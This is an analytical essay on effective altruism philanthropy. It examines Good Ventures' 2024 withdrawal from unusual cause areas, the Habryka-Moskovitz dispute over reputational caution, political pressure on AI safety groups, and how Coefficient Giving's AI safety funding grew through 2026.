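Habryka lost funding because of the decisions he criticises. Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong, and after the 2024 change he understood that it could not fund Lightcone at all. He has also said that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures is "quite bad for the world", a view he expected most readers to reject.

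Part of his quarrel seems to predate the change he describes. He says Open Philanthropy's staff discouraged him over several years from building other ways to distribute money, including Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to attract new donors. He applied for support for Lightspeed around spring 2023, waited six months and got almost nothing. He doesn't attribute that refusal to concern about Moskovitz's reputation. If the staff simply thought Lightspeed was a poor use of money, some of Lightcone's losses came from ordinary grantmaking decisions.

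The podcast gives only Habryka's side, and the hosts say that neither they nor he was happy about that. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read aloud at the end.

Some of Habryka's other evidence is guesswork. In a 2024 comment he listed about a dozen people who had shaped AI safety or the rationality community, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said that as far as he could tell, none of them could still get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they thought most important. Few of them had tested whether they would be turned down. Readers objected that several early AI safety researchers didn't need grants because they now worked at AI companies or in government. Habryka noted that the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, had been avoiding the money because of a conflict of interest,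 and he accepted at least one counterexample to his list.

Even so, Moskovitz's own comments support the two middle steps of the argument, the broad rules and the lack of exceptions. Those steps would matter even if Habryka were wrong about the motive, because a researcher with a good but strange project would also be refused funding if the donor's reason were a lack of time.

### Whether dropping the areas could help

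Good Ventures dropped causes such as shrimp welfare and digital minds, which journalists had barely noticed, so the choice was strange if it wanted to escape hostile press. One commenter pointed out that almost all the negative coverage of EA in the previous year had been about areas that would keep their funding, such as AI risk, with the manor house near Oxford as a possible exception. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR.

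This observation counts against both Habryka's first step and the strategy. A donor driven by fear of bad press would have cut AI safety, the most criticised part of the portfolio. Good Ventures kept it and dropped topics that Moskovitz found less convincing and expected to be painful. He may still have been trying to avoid future bad press. Another commenter thought it would be easy to write a damaging article about rich people in Silicon Valley worrying about robot minds while real people suffer.

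Habryka argued that the withdrawal could also cost the field money. He thought strange questions about decision theory, digital minds and the far future had attracted other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Without those questions, he argued, the next such donor might never become interested. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and thought a less strange movement might have built a much larger coalition. Both views are guesses about donors who have not yet appeared.

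### The chilling effect

A funder's exclusions can also change the behaviour of people who never apply. If the boundaries are vague, a cautious organisation will stay well inside them and perhaps tell nobody that it dropped an idea. Habryka said other organisations had told him they had received strong hints that they might lose all their funding if they began work in certain areas. He thought AI Impacts, a research group, might be at risk because of its interest in AI sentience.

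A second critic, who didn't mind Open Philanthropy avoiding parts of the rationality community, described something similar in AI policy. This critic said that people close to Open Philanthropy felt they should check before speaking or acting, and that people were criticised much more readily for acting than for not acting. The critic also said Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain several people who wanted to explain the dangers of advanced AI to policymakers, because it thought they were too inexperienced. The critic thought this was usually a mistake but allowed that it might sometimes have prevented harm. Stopping an unprepared advocate can be prudent, so these cases are hard to judge without knowing who the advocates were.

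In his response to Habryka, Moskovitz wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", that he had not been aiming for one, and that he would try to reduce it. This is often treated as an admission, but it is weaker confirmation than it sounds. He offered no observations of his own and accepted Habryka's reading of how people at Open Philanthropy felt, which he trusted more than his own because he didn't work in the office. Those people were also the funder's staff rather than its grantees, though applicants would probably have noticed if the staff had become nervous.

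The clearest test case is AI policy work aimed at conservatives. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was a major Democratic donor, and that groups would therefore avoid working with Republicans. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, answered criticisms of this kind in *lukeprog's quick takes* after the November 2024 election. He said that Good Ventures had ruled out funding only "some kinds" of right-of-centre advocacy, that it funded plenty of groups that dealt with Republicans, and that Open Philanthropy regularly sent right-of-centre proposals to other donors. He also said that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that his team had found only a few good enough proposals after years of searching.

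Habryka replied that the team didn't meet most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. The shortage of proposals is consistent with both men's accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. Few conservatives would apply if few cared about catastrophic risks from AI, or if they had heard that the main donor dislikes them.

The exchange also shows how an applicant could get the wrong idea. Muehlhauser's original post did not mention Good Ventures' limits on conservative work, and he explained them only after a reader asked about the omission. Someone deciding whether to start a conservative AI policy group would have wanted to know about both the limits and the other donors, but before he explained, they had mostly heard rumours about the limits.

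### MacAskill's "PR mentality"

Habryka's complaint is mainly about one donor, but MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, criticized the movement more broadly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert.) He wrote that after FTX collapsed, the core of EA adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for EA's brand when it should have asked which ideas were true and underappreciated. He did not claim to know what people should have done in the first months, but he thought the habit had lasted too long.

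MacAskill said this had failed even at its own goal. After a couple of years of talk about improving the brand, the main results he could see were that online discussion had dwindled and more people thought EA's time had passed. He also thought it made people worse at choosing what to work on. In his view, most of the good comes from a few choices, so a movement that avoids unpopular conclusions may do a tenth of the good it could have done.

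MacAskill added that EA would be controversial anyway. It had already angered people on the left who distrust billionaires, people on the right who disliked SB 1047 (a California AI safety bill), and people in the technology industry who resented Altman's firing. Since EA had already lost its reputation for being uncontroversial, he thought further controversy would do much less harm. In the earlier grant example, he believes C, the harm a public failure does to the mission, has fallen.

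The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the PR habit was harmful, but he advised anyone working under the EA brand to stay out of areas where its reputation would be a problem. He called the brand toxic, to the point that people use the name as a political accusation. Pete Hegseth's attack on Anthropic in February 2026 fits his view better than MacAskill's, since a movement with a bad reputation can still do new damage to its allies.

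Several replies questioned whether people had gone quiet online out of fear. An academic wrote that serious writing about EA had moved to magazines and journals, which reach more readers and do more for an author's career than a forum post. Nick Laing listed recent successes, including $310 million that the charity evaluator GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill answered that he had not meant to assess the whole movement, and that a lot of good might still be much less than the most good possible.

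Another commenter distinguished two kinds of "PR". One is refusing to discuss an idea, such as the welfare of animals that may not be sentient, which stops other people from learning about it. The other is choosing words that an audience will understand. Only the first narrows what people work on, and the commenter thought EA did too much of it and too little of the second. MacAskill agreed that careful wording was important.

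MacAskill's essay gives mixed support to the claim that fear of blame has narrowed AI safety work. He described training programmes for AI safety researchers as growing at "a prodigious pace", but worried about related topics that had almost no such programmes, including AI welfare, which Good Ventures had declined to fund. However, he gave explanations for this neglect other than fear of blame. Some employers paid new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, while people interested in the neglected topics had few organisations to join.

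Mowshowitz also thought the habit was much older than FTX. He described it as part of EA's strategy from early on, because the movement judged itself by how much money and how many people it attracted. If he is right, fear of blame after the three episodes may have strengthened the habit but did not create it. He also attributed the habit more to wanting growth than to fear, although both would lead people to protect the brand.

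Mowshowitz's main recent example shows how hard it is to identify this motive from outside. He claimed that leading EA figures, including MacAskill, had dismissed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it was bad for EA's image. The book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A reader replied that one of the reviews did give that impression, but that MacAskill, in his review, had seemed interested in whether the arguments supported the conclusion. Another reader thought Mowshowitz could not see why anyone would disagree with the book except out of worry about PR.

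### Dropping the name

Some people and organisations have also moved away from the EA label. MacAskill wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities, and that much of the movement's intellectual core seemed to have abandoned it. He wanted experienced people to "own their EA affiliation" again. One commenter called many uses of "EA adjacent" farcical, and said his essay had helped persuade them to put effective altruism back in their Twitter profile.

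The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which came out of EA, now focuses on helping people make AI go well. One of its staff argued in a memo that their team should still teach EA ideas and encourage people to join the community. The change of focus looks like a response to the speed of AI progress, and nothing in the memo's case for keeping EA ideas suggests that fear of blame motivated it.

The argument for using the effective altruism label less also predates the scandals. In June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, Claire Zabel advised people who recruited for work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to talk more about the risks and less about effective altruism. She reasoned that people can want to prevent a catastrophe without accepting a whole philosophy. MacAskill thought this might have been good advice at the time but that FTX and the AI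 boom had since pushed people too far in that direction, and Zabel agreed.

She added that most of the people who had gone quiet still held the same values and were working hard on the same problems. If so, dropping the name has harmed AI safety less than dropping a research topic would. MacAskill worried about newcomers, who now hear less from experienced people about which problems are neglected.

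## The case that the caution was responsible

Dustin Moskovitz thought readers focused far too much on bad press as a reason for Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from unusual causes. He also cited his sense of responsibility for what his money funded, his limited energy, and his doubts about some of the work. Luke Muehlhauser defended Open Philanthropy's record on conservative AI policy by arguing that good projects were scarcer than money. Both men wrote before the worst of the political attacks on AI safety groups, which have made it harder to dismiss concern about reputation as vanity.

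### What Moskovitz affirmed and took back

Moskovitz called Habryka's guess about his motives "basically right" but later took it back. Much of the confusion came from the word "or". Habryka had mentioned work that damaged the couple's public reputation, "or" that was weird in ways that might hurt them. Moskovitz later explained that he had taken the words after "or" to cover more than reputation, and had been pleased to see them. Habryka's later comments seemed to him to be only about PR, so he decided he had been wrong to agree. Habryka replied that he hadn't meant only PR either.

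The two men may therefore have disagreed less than the argument suggests. But one reader said it was hard to tell what Moskovitz believed, pointing out that he made reputation sound central in his early comments and stressed limited energy in his later ones. Moskovitz asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him.

That has become harder to do accurately, because some copies of the discussion label both him and at least one person arguing against him "anonymous". A copy of his old profile page shows several of the most informative comments under his own name.

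### Responsibility, energy and conviction

In one of those comments, Moskovitz wrote that he cared about where his responsibility lay and where the money came from. He was tired of seeing "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". A forum user later connected his objections to Manifest 2024, a conference at Lightcone's venue that drew criticism because some attendees held racist views. Moskovitz blamed the rationality community's habit of "decoupling", or judging what someone says on one topic separately from their offensive opinions on others. Another user replied that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an EA one. Either way, Moskovitz's objection was moral, and he could have held it even if no journalist had noticed the event.

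Moskovitz also said that every cause he funded took some of his energy, and that he found this harder when he lacked conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without becoming convinced that it should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small but growing, and more small areas like it kept appearing. He had deferred to other people's judgement until it "became too much". Good Ventures' official statement is consistent with his account. The foundation had added many new areas as it worked toward a rate of giving that would eventually spend down the fortune, and it admitted that it had not planned properly for the time its leaders would need to engage with each one.

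Moskovitz was willing to put up with personal strain for work he believed in. He called his national political work in 2024 "a stressful side hustle" and described anxiety about possible retribution for it. Political work can make much more powerful enemies than shrimp welfare. If he had only wanted to avoid attacks, he would have dropped the politics first.

He said Good Ventures had looked for areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". Weighing both is an ordinary way to decide what to give up when time is short.

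Moskovitz also thought unusual causes hurt the wider movement. He said digital minds research encourages people to think AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He had also watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as his own giving spread into more areas, and he believed the two were related.

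FTX's collapse also removed a large donor, which affected him in a way that had little to do with blame. He said that when FTX appeared, the field seemed to be gaining more large donors, and that when it disappeared he became "quite fixated" on the problem again. He could no longer believe that "tomorrow, there will be more of us." Without a second large donor to take on the odd causes, he had to fund them himself or watch many of them struggle. So the collapse could have made him choosier even if nobody had ever associated him with Bankman-Fried.

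### What the withdrawal cost

Moskovitz accepted that he was leaving value unrealised, but the loss may be smaller than it sounds. According to a reply under the announcement, the farm animal welfare budget would not shrink, and money from the dropped areas would go to other work for farm animals. Animals therefore gained from the change if Moskovitz was right to prefer chickens to insects, and if he was wrong, they lost the difference between what the insect work would have achieved and what the chicken work achieved, not the full value of the insect work.

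Good Ventures hoped that other donors would fund some of the work it had dropped, and that more sources of money would make the fields more resilient. One commenter first thought that something was going wrong but came to see the withdrawal as healthy. They thought that a project's supporters should be people who wholeheartedly believe in it, and that the best of the dropped work would probably find such people, but they were nervous that some great projects would suffer in the meantime.

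That risk depends partly on how a donor leaves. Berger apologised to grantees for the "negative surprise", and another commenter wondered whether the transition was too quick. The commenter compared it to a mass layoff, where US rules require more notice because many people will be looking for the same kind of job at once. Even a donor with good reasons for leaving a field can owe it a slower exit, because organisations that lose the same funder at once have to compete for whatever money is left.

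### A funder that explains less

Readers wanted to know which grants Moskovitz regretted and why. He refused to discuss specific decisions, because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area", and said he would be "less legible instead", meaning less transparent. His grants were becoming easier to understand, however, because the areas he dropped were among the hardest to explain.

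A funder can avoid arguments both by favouring grants that are easy to defend and by explaining itself less, though the two choices seem contradictory. Few people will ask about an obviously reasonable grant, and critics have less to dispute when a funder doesn't publish its reasoning.

Moskovitz clarified that he mostly meant attacks not from journalists but from effective altruists, who wanted to debate exactly where he drew his lines, both in the comments and in private messages. He joked that he and his colleagues hadn't communicated more on the forum "because we've communicated on the forum before". The discussion gave his complaint some support, since he spent hours answering questions, felt "incapable of being heard correctly", and said he would stop.

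But saying less also draws criticism. The other anonymous commenter said the main complaint in their circles was that Open Philanthropy was secretive and made huge decisions after consulting only a few trusted people who agreed with each other. The commenter worried that this would put off neutral outsiders too. Someone else suggested that confusion builds up when a funder says little, then comes out all at once when somebody finally answers questions. That may be why a short announcement that did not list the dropped areas attracted 145 comments.

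A funder that doesn't explain its decisions also hides its good reasons. If it turns down one proposal after careful study and another because it looks embarrassing, and explains neither decision, applicants will guess why, and some will assume embarrassment in both cases. Muehlhauser complained that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined to fund something were wrong, but wrong guesses are to be expected when a funder gives no reasons.

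One commenter proposed a compromise in the debate over conservative AI policy. They thought it was generally wrong to criticise donors for refusing work that conflicts with their values, but that a funder as important as Good Ventures should say clearly which kinds of work it won't support, because people plan their careers around it. Someone who learns that the main donor won't pay for a neglected kind of work might take a well-paid job and fund it themselves. A funder could publish such a list without defending each rejection. The list wouldn't end the arguments, since people were already debating the limits on what Moskovitz would fund, but it would have told grantees what they most needed to know.

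### Muehlhauser on conservative AI policy

Habryka had argued that conservative AI policy work was short of money because of the main donor's politics. Muehlhauser replied that his team had money available but few good opportunities to spend it on, which was the most specific defence anyone gave of Open Philanthropy's record.

He said that most people working on AI governance were left of centre and mostly knew other people on the left. His team therefore considered work aimed at conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and counted it in a proposal's favour that it came from the right. Good Ventures had limits on this work, but he described them as fuzzy and thought they might change.

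A refusal from Good Ventures didn't necessarily end a project either. Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists about catastrophic risks. In the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. These donors turned down most of the recommendations, but Muehlhauser said the intended grantees often got funded anyway. He thought some groups were better off with a different donor. For example, a policy organisation outside the United States might do better with local money, and others might want to avoid Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

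Habryka thought this overstated how full a replacement the other donors were. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied it and pointed to a large project with several donors. Habryka calculated that the project brought in about $20 million a year from donors other than Good Ventures. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million a year, compared with roughly $600 million from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy would need about three such projects every year for the other donors' share to exceed 5%, and he had not seen them.

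However, Habryka conceded that Good Ventures' share could be substantially lower in AI governance and policy, which he knew less about. This was Muehlhauser's area and the one they were arguing about. So the 95% figure could be right for Open Philanthropy as a whole and still be little help in judging whether a conservative AI policy group could find money.

Habryka's better objection was that the staff's own judgements might be biased. Open Philanthropy had to stay on good terms with its main donor, so he expected it to be worse at estimating a project's value when the donor had strong feelings about reputation. If he was right, Muehlhauser's team could sincerely report a shortage of good conservative proposals after underrating some it saw. Habryka knew of one or two projects in this area that eventually found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser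 guessed that his team hadn't found them promising enough, but he wasn't sure. Neither man named the projects, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

Good Ventures later loosened its limits. In October 2025 Berger said it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. He didn't consider this a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was already working more with other donors. This is consistent with Muehlhauser's claim that money had not been the main obstacle. But Republicans now controlled the White House and Congress, so almost any funder interested in AI policy had more reason than before to support conservative groups.

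Muehlhauser didn't sound frightened of the AI companies. He wrote that they were creating "enormous risks to humanity", that their safety precautions were inadequate, and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. Some readers seemed to doubt how common such criticism was, so he posted examples a colleague had collected. He then had to remove two because they came from journalists at *Future Perfect*, which Open Philanthropy had never funded.

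### When a bad reputation hurts the work

AI policy groups depend on other people's willingness to work with them, as the Horizon fellowship shows. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the programme's first cohort. Horizon's AI fellows went on to work at the Defense and State Departments and on two congressional committees important to AI rules. Press coverage described these placements as part of a web of influence Open Philanthropy had built in Washington. If an office turns away a well-qualified fellow because the funder has become an embarrassment, that harms the mission, whether or not anyone blames the grant officer.

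The fight over California's SB 1047 showed how much opposition AI safety policy could attract. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and prominent technology investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. But the state legislature had passed it, which gave companies and investors a reason to take its supporters seriously as opponents.

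In early August 2025, while California was considering another AI bill, SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed two of the bill's supporters, the AI safety non-profit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin accused the company of intimidation. In *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), NBC News counted at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI that had received subpoenas, which the non-profits called overly broad. The Decoder reports that The Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena, and that OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, among others.

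Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the subpoenas were part of the company's legal battle with Elon Musk, and that Encode had sided with Musk early on. According to The Decoder, Kwon said OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors and was not suing Encode or Calvin. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

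Even if Kwon was right that this was routine, it was a serious burden for a small organisation. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz quotes someone at Encode who called it "the most stressful period of my professional life". A funder considering a similar group in late 2025 would have had to allow for legal costs and lost staff time. The funder's own connections could also matter. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so a group that took his money might find it awkward to answer questions about ties to OpenAI's competitors.

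Government officials were also attacking the field's donors. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reported that Kwon and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, separately suggested that some advocates were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. Safety groups called this another attempt to intimidate critics. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he meant a network of effective altruist billionaires backed by Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz.

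The pressure continued in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks had equated calls for stronger safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance. Pete Hegseth attacked Anthropic in February. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of Sacks, he left his White House role on 26 March, but the president had announced the day before that Sacks would co-chair a council of science and technology advisers.

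Moskovitz was already worried about political retribution in 2024, when many commenters were still discussing his concerns as a matter of image. That is a fairer point in his favour than these attacks, which came too late to have caused the 2024 withdrawal. Treating them as proof that he chose well would be outcome bias.

The attacks also suggest that Good Ventures' withdrawal from shrimp welfare and digital minds did little to protect Moskovitz. Sacks criticized the funding of AI safety, which Good Ventures had continued, and grouped Moskovitz with Bankman-Fried three years after Moskovitz had condemned Bankman-Fried.

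Fear of political retaliation is different from fear of being judged by results. A funder can hope that a good record will protect it from blame for failures, but not from opponents who dislike its goals. Success may even make it a bigger target, because those opponents have more reason to go after a group that helps pass a law than one whose campaign fails. If AI safety funders became more careful in 2025 because they expected subpoenas and hostile officials, their caution is not evidence that past failures had made them afraid of blame.

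### Whose cost was it?

Whether the 2024 withdrawal was defensive or prudent depends largely on whether Moskovitz was trying to protect himself or the mission. Nobody can put numbers on the potential harm to either, as in the earlier grant example, but his comments and behaviour give some clues.

Moskovitz wanted other people to fund the work he was leaving, and called himself "explicitly pro-funding by others". If digital minds research made AI safety look foolish, it could do that no matter who funded it, so a donor worried only about the mission might have hoped that nobody would. This suggests that Moskovitz was also worried about harm to himself.

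A commenter raised the related problem that other funders might care less about the movement's image, so handing over the work could leave the movement worse off. Moskovitz answered that spreading projects across funders reduces some of the risks, some of the time. This is plausible when the harm comes from association. A critic can more easily use research on the feelings of machines to ridicule AI safety if one person funds both than if they have separate donors.

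The withdrawal is also hard to explain as a way to escape blame, because it brought Moskovitz a good deal of blame. Rejecting a grant usually looks safe because nobody sees what the grant would have achieved. In this case the grantees knew what they had lost, and many of their friends used the same forum. Moskovitz complained that people blamed him even for things Good Ventures didn't do. He may have preferred criticism from effective altruists to criticism from the wider public, but he can't have expected to avoid criticism altogether.

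Moskovitz's sense of responsibility doesn't fit either side of the grant example. Anonymity would free an officer from the fear of personal blame, but Moskovitz would still have known that he had paid for something he objected to. He told Habryka that he was trying to "get back into integrity" with his own values. One commenter compared him to a virtue ethicist, who cares about acting well, rather than a utilitarian, who judges actions by their results. Moskovitz replied that whether he endorsed the work explained some of his thinking but not all of it. Effective altruists may find this disappointing, since their movement asks donors to put results first. But the disagreement is about what a donor owes the world, and a brave person could agree with Moskovitz.

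Moskovitz's limited attention affected the mission as well as him. Suppose an unusual area does 6 units of good a year but takes ten hours of a donor's time, and the donor could do 1 unit of good with each of those hours by working on AI safety. Funding the area then leaves the mission 4 units worse off, even if the donor mainly experiences it as stress. Moskovitz said he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety", so this could describe his situation, but nobody has tried to measure it.

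Habryka doubted that the hours were necessary. He pointed out that billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without losing much influence, and thought Moskovitz could fund good work without explaining or defending all of it. But grantees, unlike yachts, hold conferences and campaign for laws. In the Boudin case, critics had already held Moskovitz responsible for what a grantee did years later, and Moskovitz doubted that an intermediary would shield him.

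Good Ventures' later behaviour is weak evidence against the simplest explanation, that it left digital minds research mainly because it feared attack. It had reopened the area by 1 October 2025, after OpenAI had begun serving subpoenas and while Sacks was working in the White House. A donor driven mainly by that fear would have had more reason to stay away then than in 2024. Moskovitz may have had more time by then, or have changed his mind. The topic may also have become less strange, so that returning to it took less courage.

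Even if all of the donor's reasons were good, they would not justify every cautious decision his staff and grantees made because of him. A grant officer who drops a promising proposal for fear of annoying the donor, without asking him, is making a defensive decision whatever the donor's motives are.

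## What the grant record shows

Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about why Good Ventures dropped several areas in 2024. The reason may matter little for the amount of funding, since the dropped areas made up less than 5% of the foundation's giving and Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown several times over since then. It is harder to tell whether funding also became more cautious, because a list of grants leaves out the projects a funder turned down.

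### The pause and the higher bar

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants in November 2022, while FTX was collapsing. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. The pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how his staff had set a new bar for funding.

Open Philanthropy ranked nearly every longtermist grant it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. It ranked one grant above another if it would have chosen that grant when it could make only one of the two. It then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what it could spend each year if its money had to last 20 to 50 years. Under the new guidance, it would fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would fund tier 5 grants only under certain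 conditions, such as when a grant would take little time to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending in those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules.

Under its higher bar, Open Philanthropy would have turned down about 45% of what it had recently funded. A shortage of money is enough to explain this large change. Karnofsky wrote that these had not been bad grants, and that the bar had risen because other funding had declined while the field had grown. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or go up. The rankings combined rough estimates of impact with grantmakers' intuitions, so worries about reputation could have influenced them, but he did not list reputation as a criterion.

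The condition on tier 5 could have made the grants more legible even if no one feared blame. Suppose two borderline proposals are equally good, one from a well-known laboratory and one from a stranger with an odd plan. The stranger's proposal takes longer to check, so it is more likely to fail the condition.

That winter, in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy also invited people who had lost funding from the FTX Future Fund to apply, and promised to judge them by its usual standard. A funder afraid of scandal would probably have avoided this, since few groups can have been more embarrassing to be associated with at the time.

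Open Philanthropy had already held back some of its safest giving too. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to the charities GiveWell recommends, such as those that prevent malaria, but gave $350 million, which was still more than the $300 million of the year before. It cited a fall in the stock market and said it had changed its plans midway through the year, which was before FTX collapsed. GiveWell later reported a further reduction, which it attributed to Open Philanthropy's smaller assets and a shift in strategy toward other areas. A donor afraid of blame would have had little reason to cut grants to malaria charities, which are about as easy to defend as any grants.

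### Funding from 2022 to 2026

No single data series covers the whole period. The most useful source for the first two years is *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which combines the public records of several funders, including Open Philanthropy. One reader calculated from it that, after inflation, longtermist giving fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, global health giving by 9%, and animal welfare giving by 23%. The data didn't include FTX's own grants, so longtermist projects lost more than these figures show.

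The post's author first concluded that EA funding was in steady decline, but withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for missing funders and unpublished grants. The author's breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants also suggested that funding had risen for AI and stayed about the same for other global catastrophic risks. The 13% fall is therefore weak evidence that AI safety funding fell.

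Good Ventures withdrew from its unusual funding areas in June 2024 and partly reversed that decision on 1 October 2025. It reopened only digital minds as a whole area. It would consider right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller topics, such as research on humanity's long-run prospects, case by case.

The next day, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) appealed to other donors. It said that even after the reopening, Good Ventures still declined some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups.

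AI funding was already growing. The most consistent figures come from two 2026 Coefficient Giving publications, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

| What Coefficient Giving counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety team only | $46 million | $157 million | No figure |
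| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, it committed $352 million to the work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025. The increase seems to have surprised its leadership. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could grow later.

These amounts are commitments, and some of the money will be spent over several years. The first row doesn't list policy work, where the donor's political limits applied, so growth in that row is weak evidence of whether conservative groups found it easier to get money.

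Mixing categories can greatly exaggerate the growth. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding at $63.6 million, while the table gives $168 million or $46 million, depending on the row. Comparing the $46 million with the $1 billion expected in 2026 gives more than twentyfold growth. The first row, which uses the same category for both years, shows about a sixfold increase.

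Other funders' grants grew too. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the AI grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, at $13.2 million in 2024. They rose to about $29 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The running total on its website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Adding these totals would count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. But growth at several funders at once suggests a shared cause, such as faster AI progress, more than a change in any one funder's fear of blame.

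### Why a bigger budget doesn't settle it

A funder can become more conventional even while it spends more on unusual projects. Suppose it spends 10% of $168 million on them one year and 3% of $1 billion two years later. Unusual projects now get $30 million instead of about $17 million, but their share of the total has fallen. Someone who wants to know whether the funder has become more cautious would look at that share, and at whether unusual proposals now have to meet a higher standard than ordinary ones.

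An exclusion can also lose more good as a funder's budget grows. Suppose a funder refuses an odd project that would do 12 units of good and instead funds one that does 10, losing 2 units. With a larger budget, it funds projects further down its list, and the next ordinary project might do only 6 units. Refusing the same odd project now loses 6 units. So growth doesn't make up for an exclusion that is still in force, even if the excluded work is a tiny part of what the funder could support.

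The closest thing to a public estimate of this gap is in an appeal Coefficient Giving made to other donors. Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least valuable ones Good Ventures was still making. If the right figure were three, moving $1 million from a marginal grant to a recommended one would do as much good as adding $2 million in marginal grants.

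One donor's caution accounts for at most part of that difference, because Coefficient Giving gave several reasons for it. Some groups wanted to depend less on Good Ventures or, as Muehlhauser had also pointed out, did better with local money. Money from other donors would still have those advantages if Good Ventures were willing to fund anything. The estimate also comes from a fundraising appeal, so Coefficient Giving had a reason to make the opportunities sound good.

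### Large grants and new organisations

Coefficient Giving is now willing to risk failing on a large scale. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, including AI and biosecurity, came in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant to date was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. If Resolution achieves nothing, critics will be able to point to a single $160 million failure. A funder that cared mostly about avoiding such failures would have divided the money among many established groups.

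But a high-variance grant can still be easy to defend. Irving is well known in the field. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute may fail, but few people would call it foolish to back a mathematician of his standing. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation, which is impressive, but it doesn't show how the same proposal would have fared coming from someone unknown.

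Much of the other money went to organisations with a track record. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they try to evade control, received $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient Giving's staff later recommended giving it more than $70 million over the next two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, more than double its support over the previous four years.

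Redwood, Epoch, Resolution and Tsimerman's institute together have more than $300 million in commitments. Renewing a successful grantee is hard to criticise, but it may also be the best use of the money. The funder's staff already know how the organisation works, and one renewal can distribute tens of millions of dollars with less effort than many small grants.

Coefficient Giving is also trying to create grantees. With the 2026 funding update, it launched Project Tailwind to find people who could start ambitious AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* describes a programme of talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, and pitch days and workshops run with other groups. It compares AI to aviation, which has accident investigators and certification authorities, and says that AI lacked such institutions until recently.

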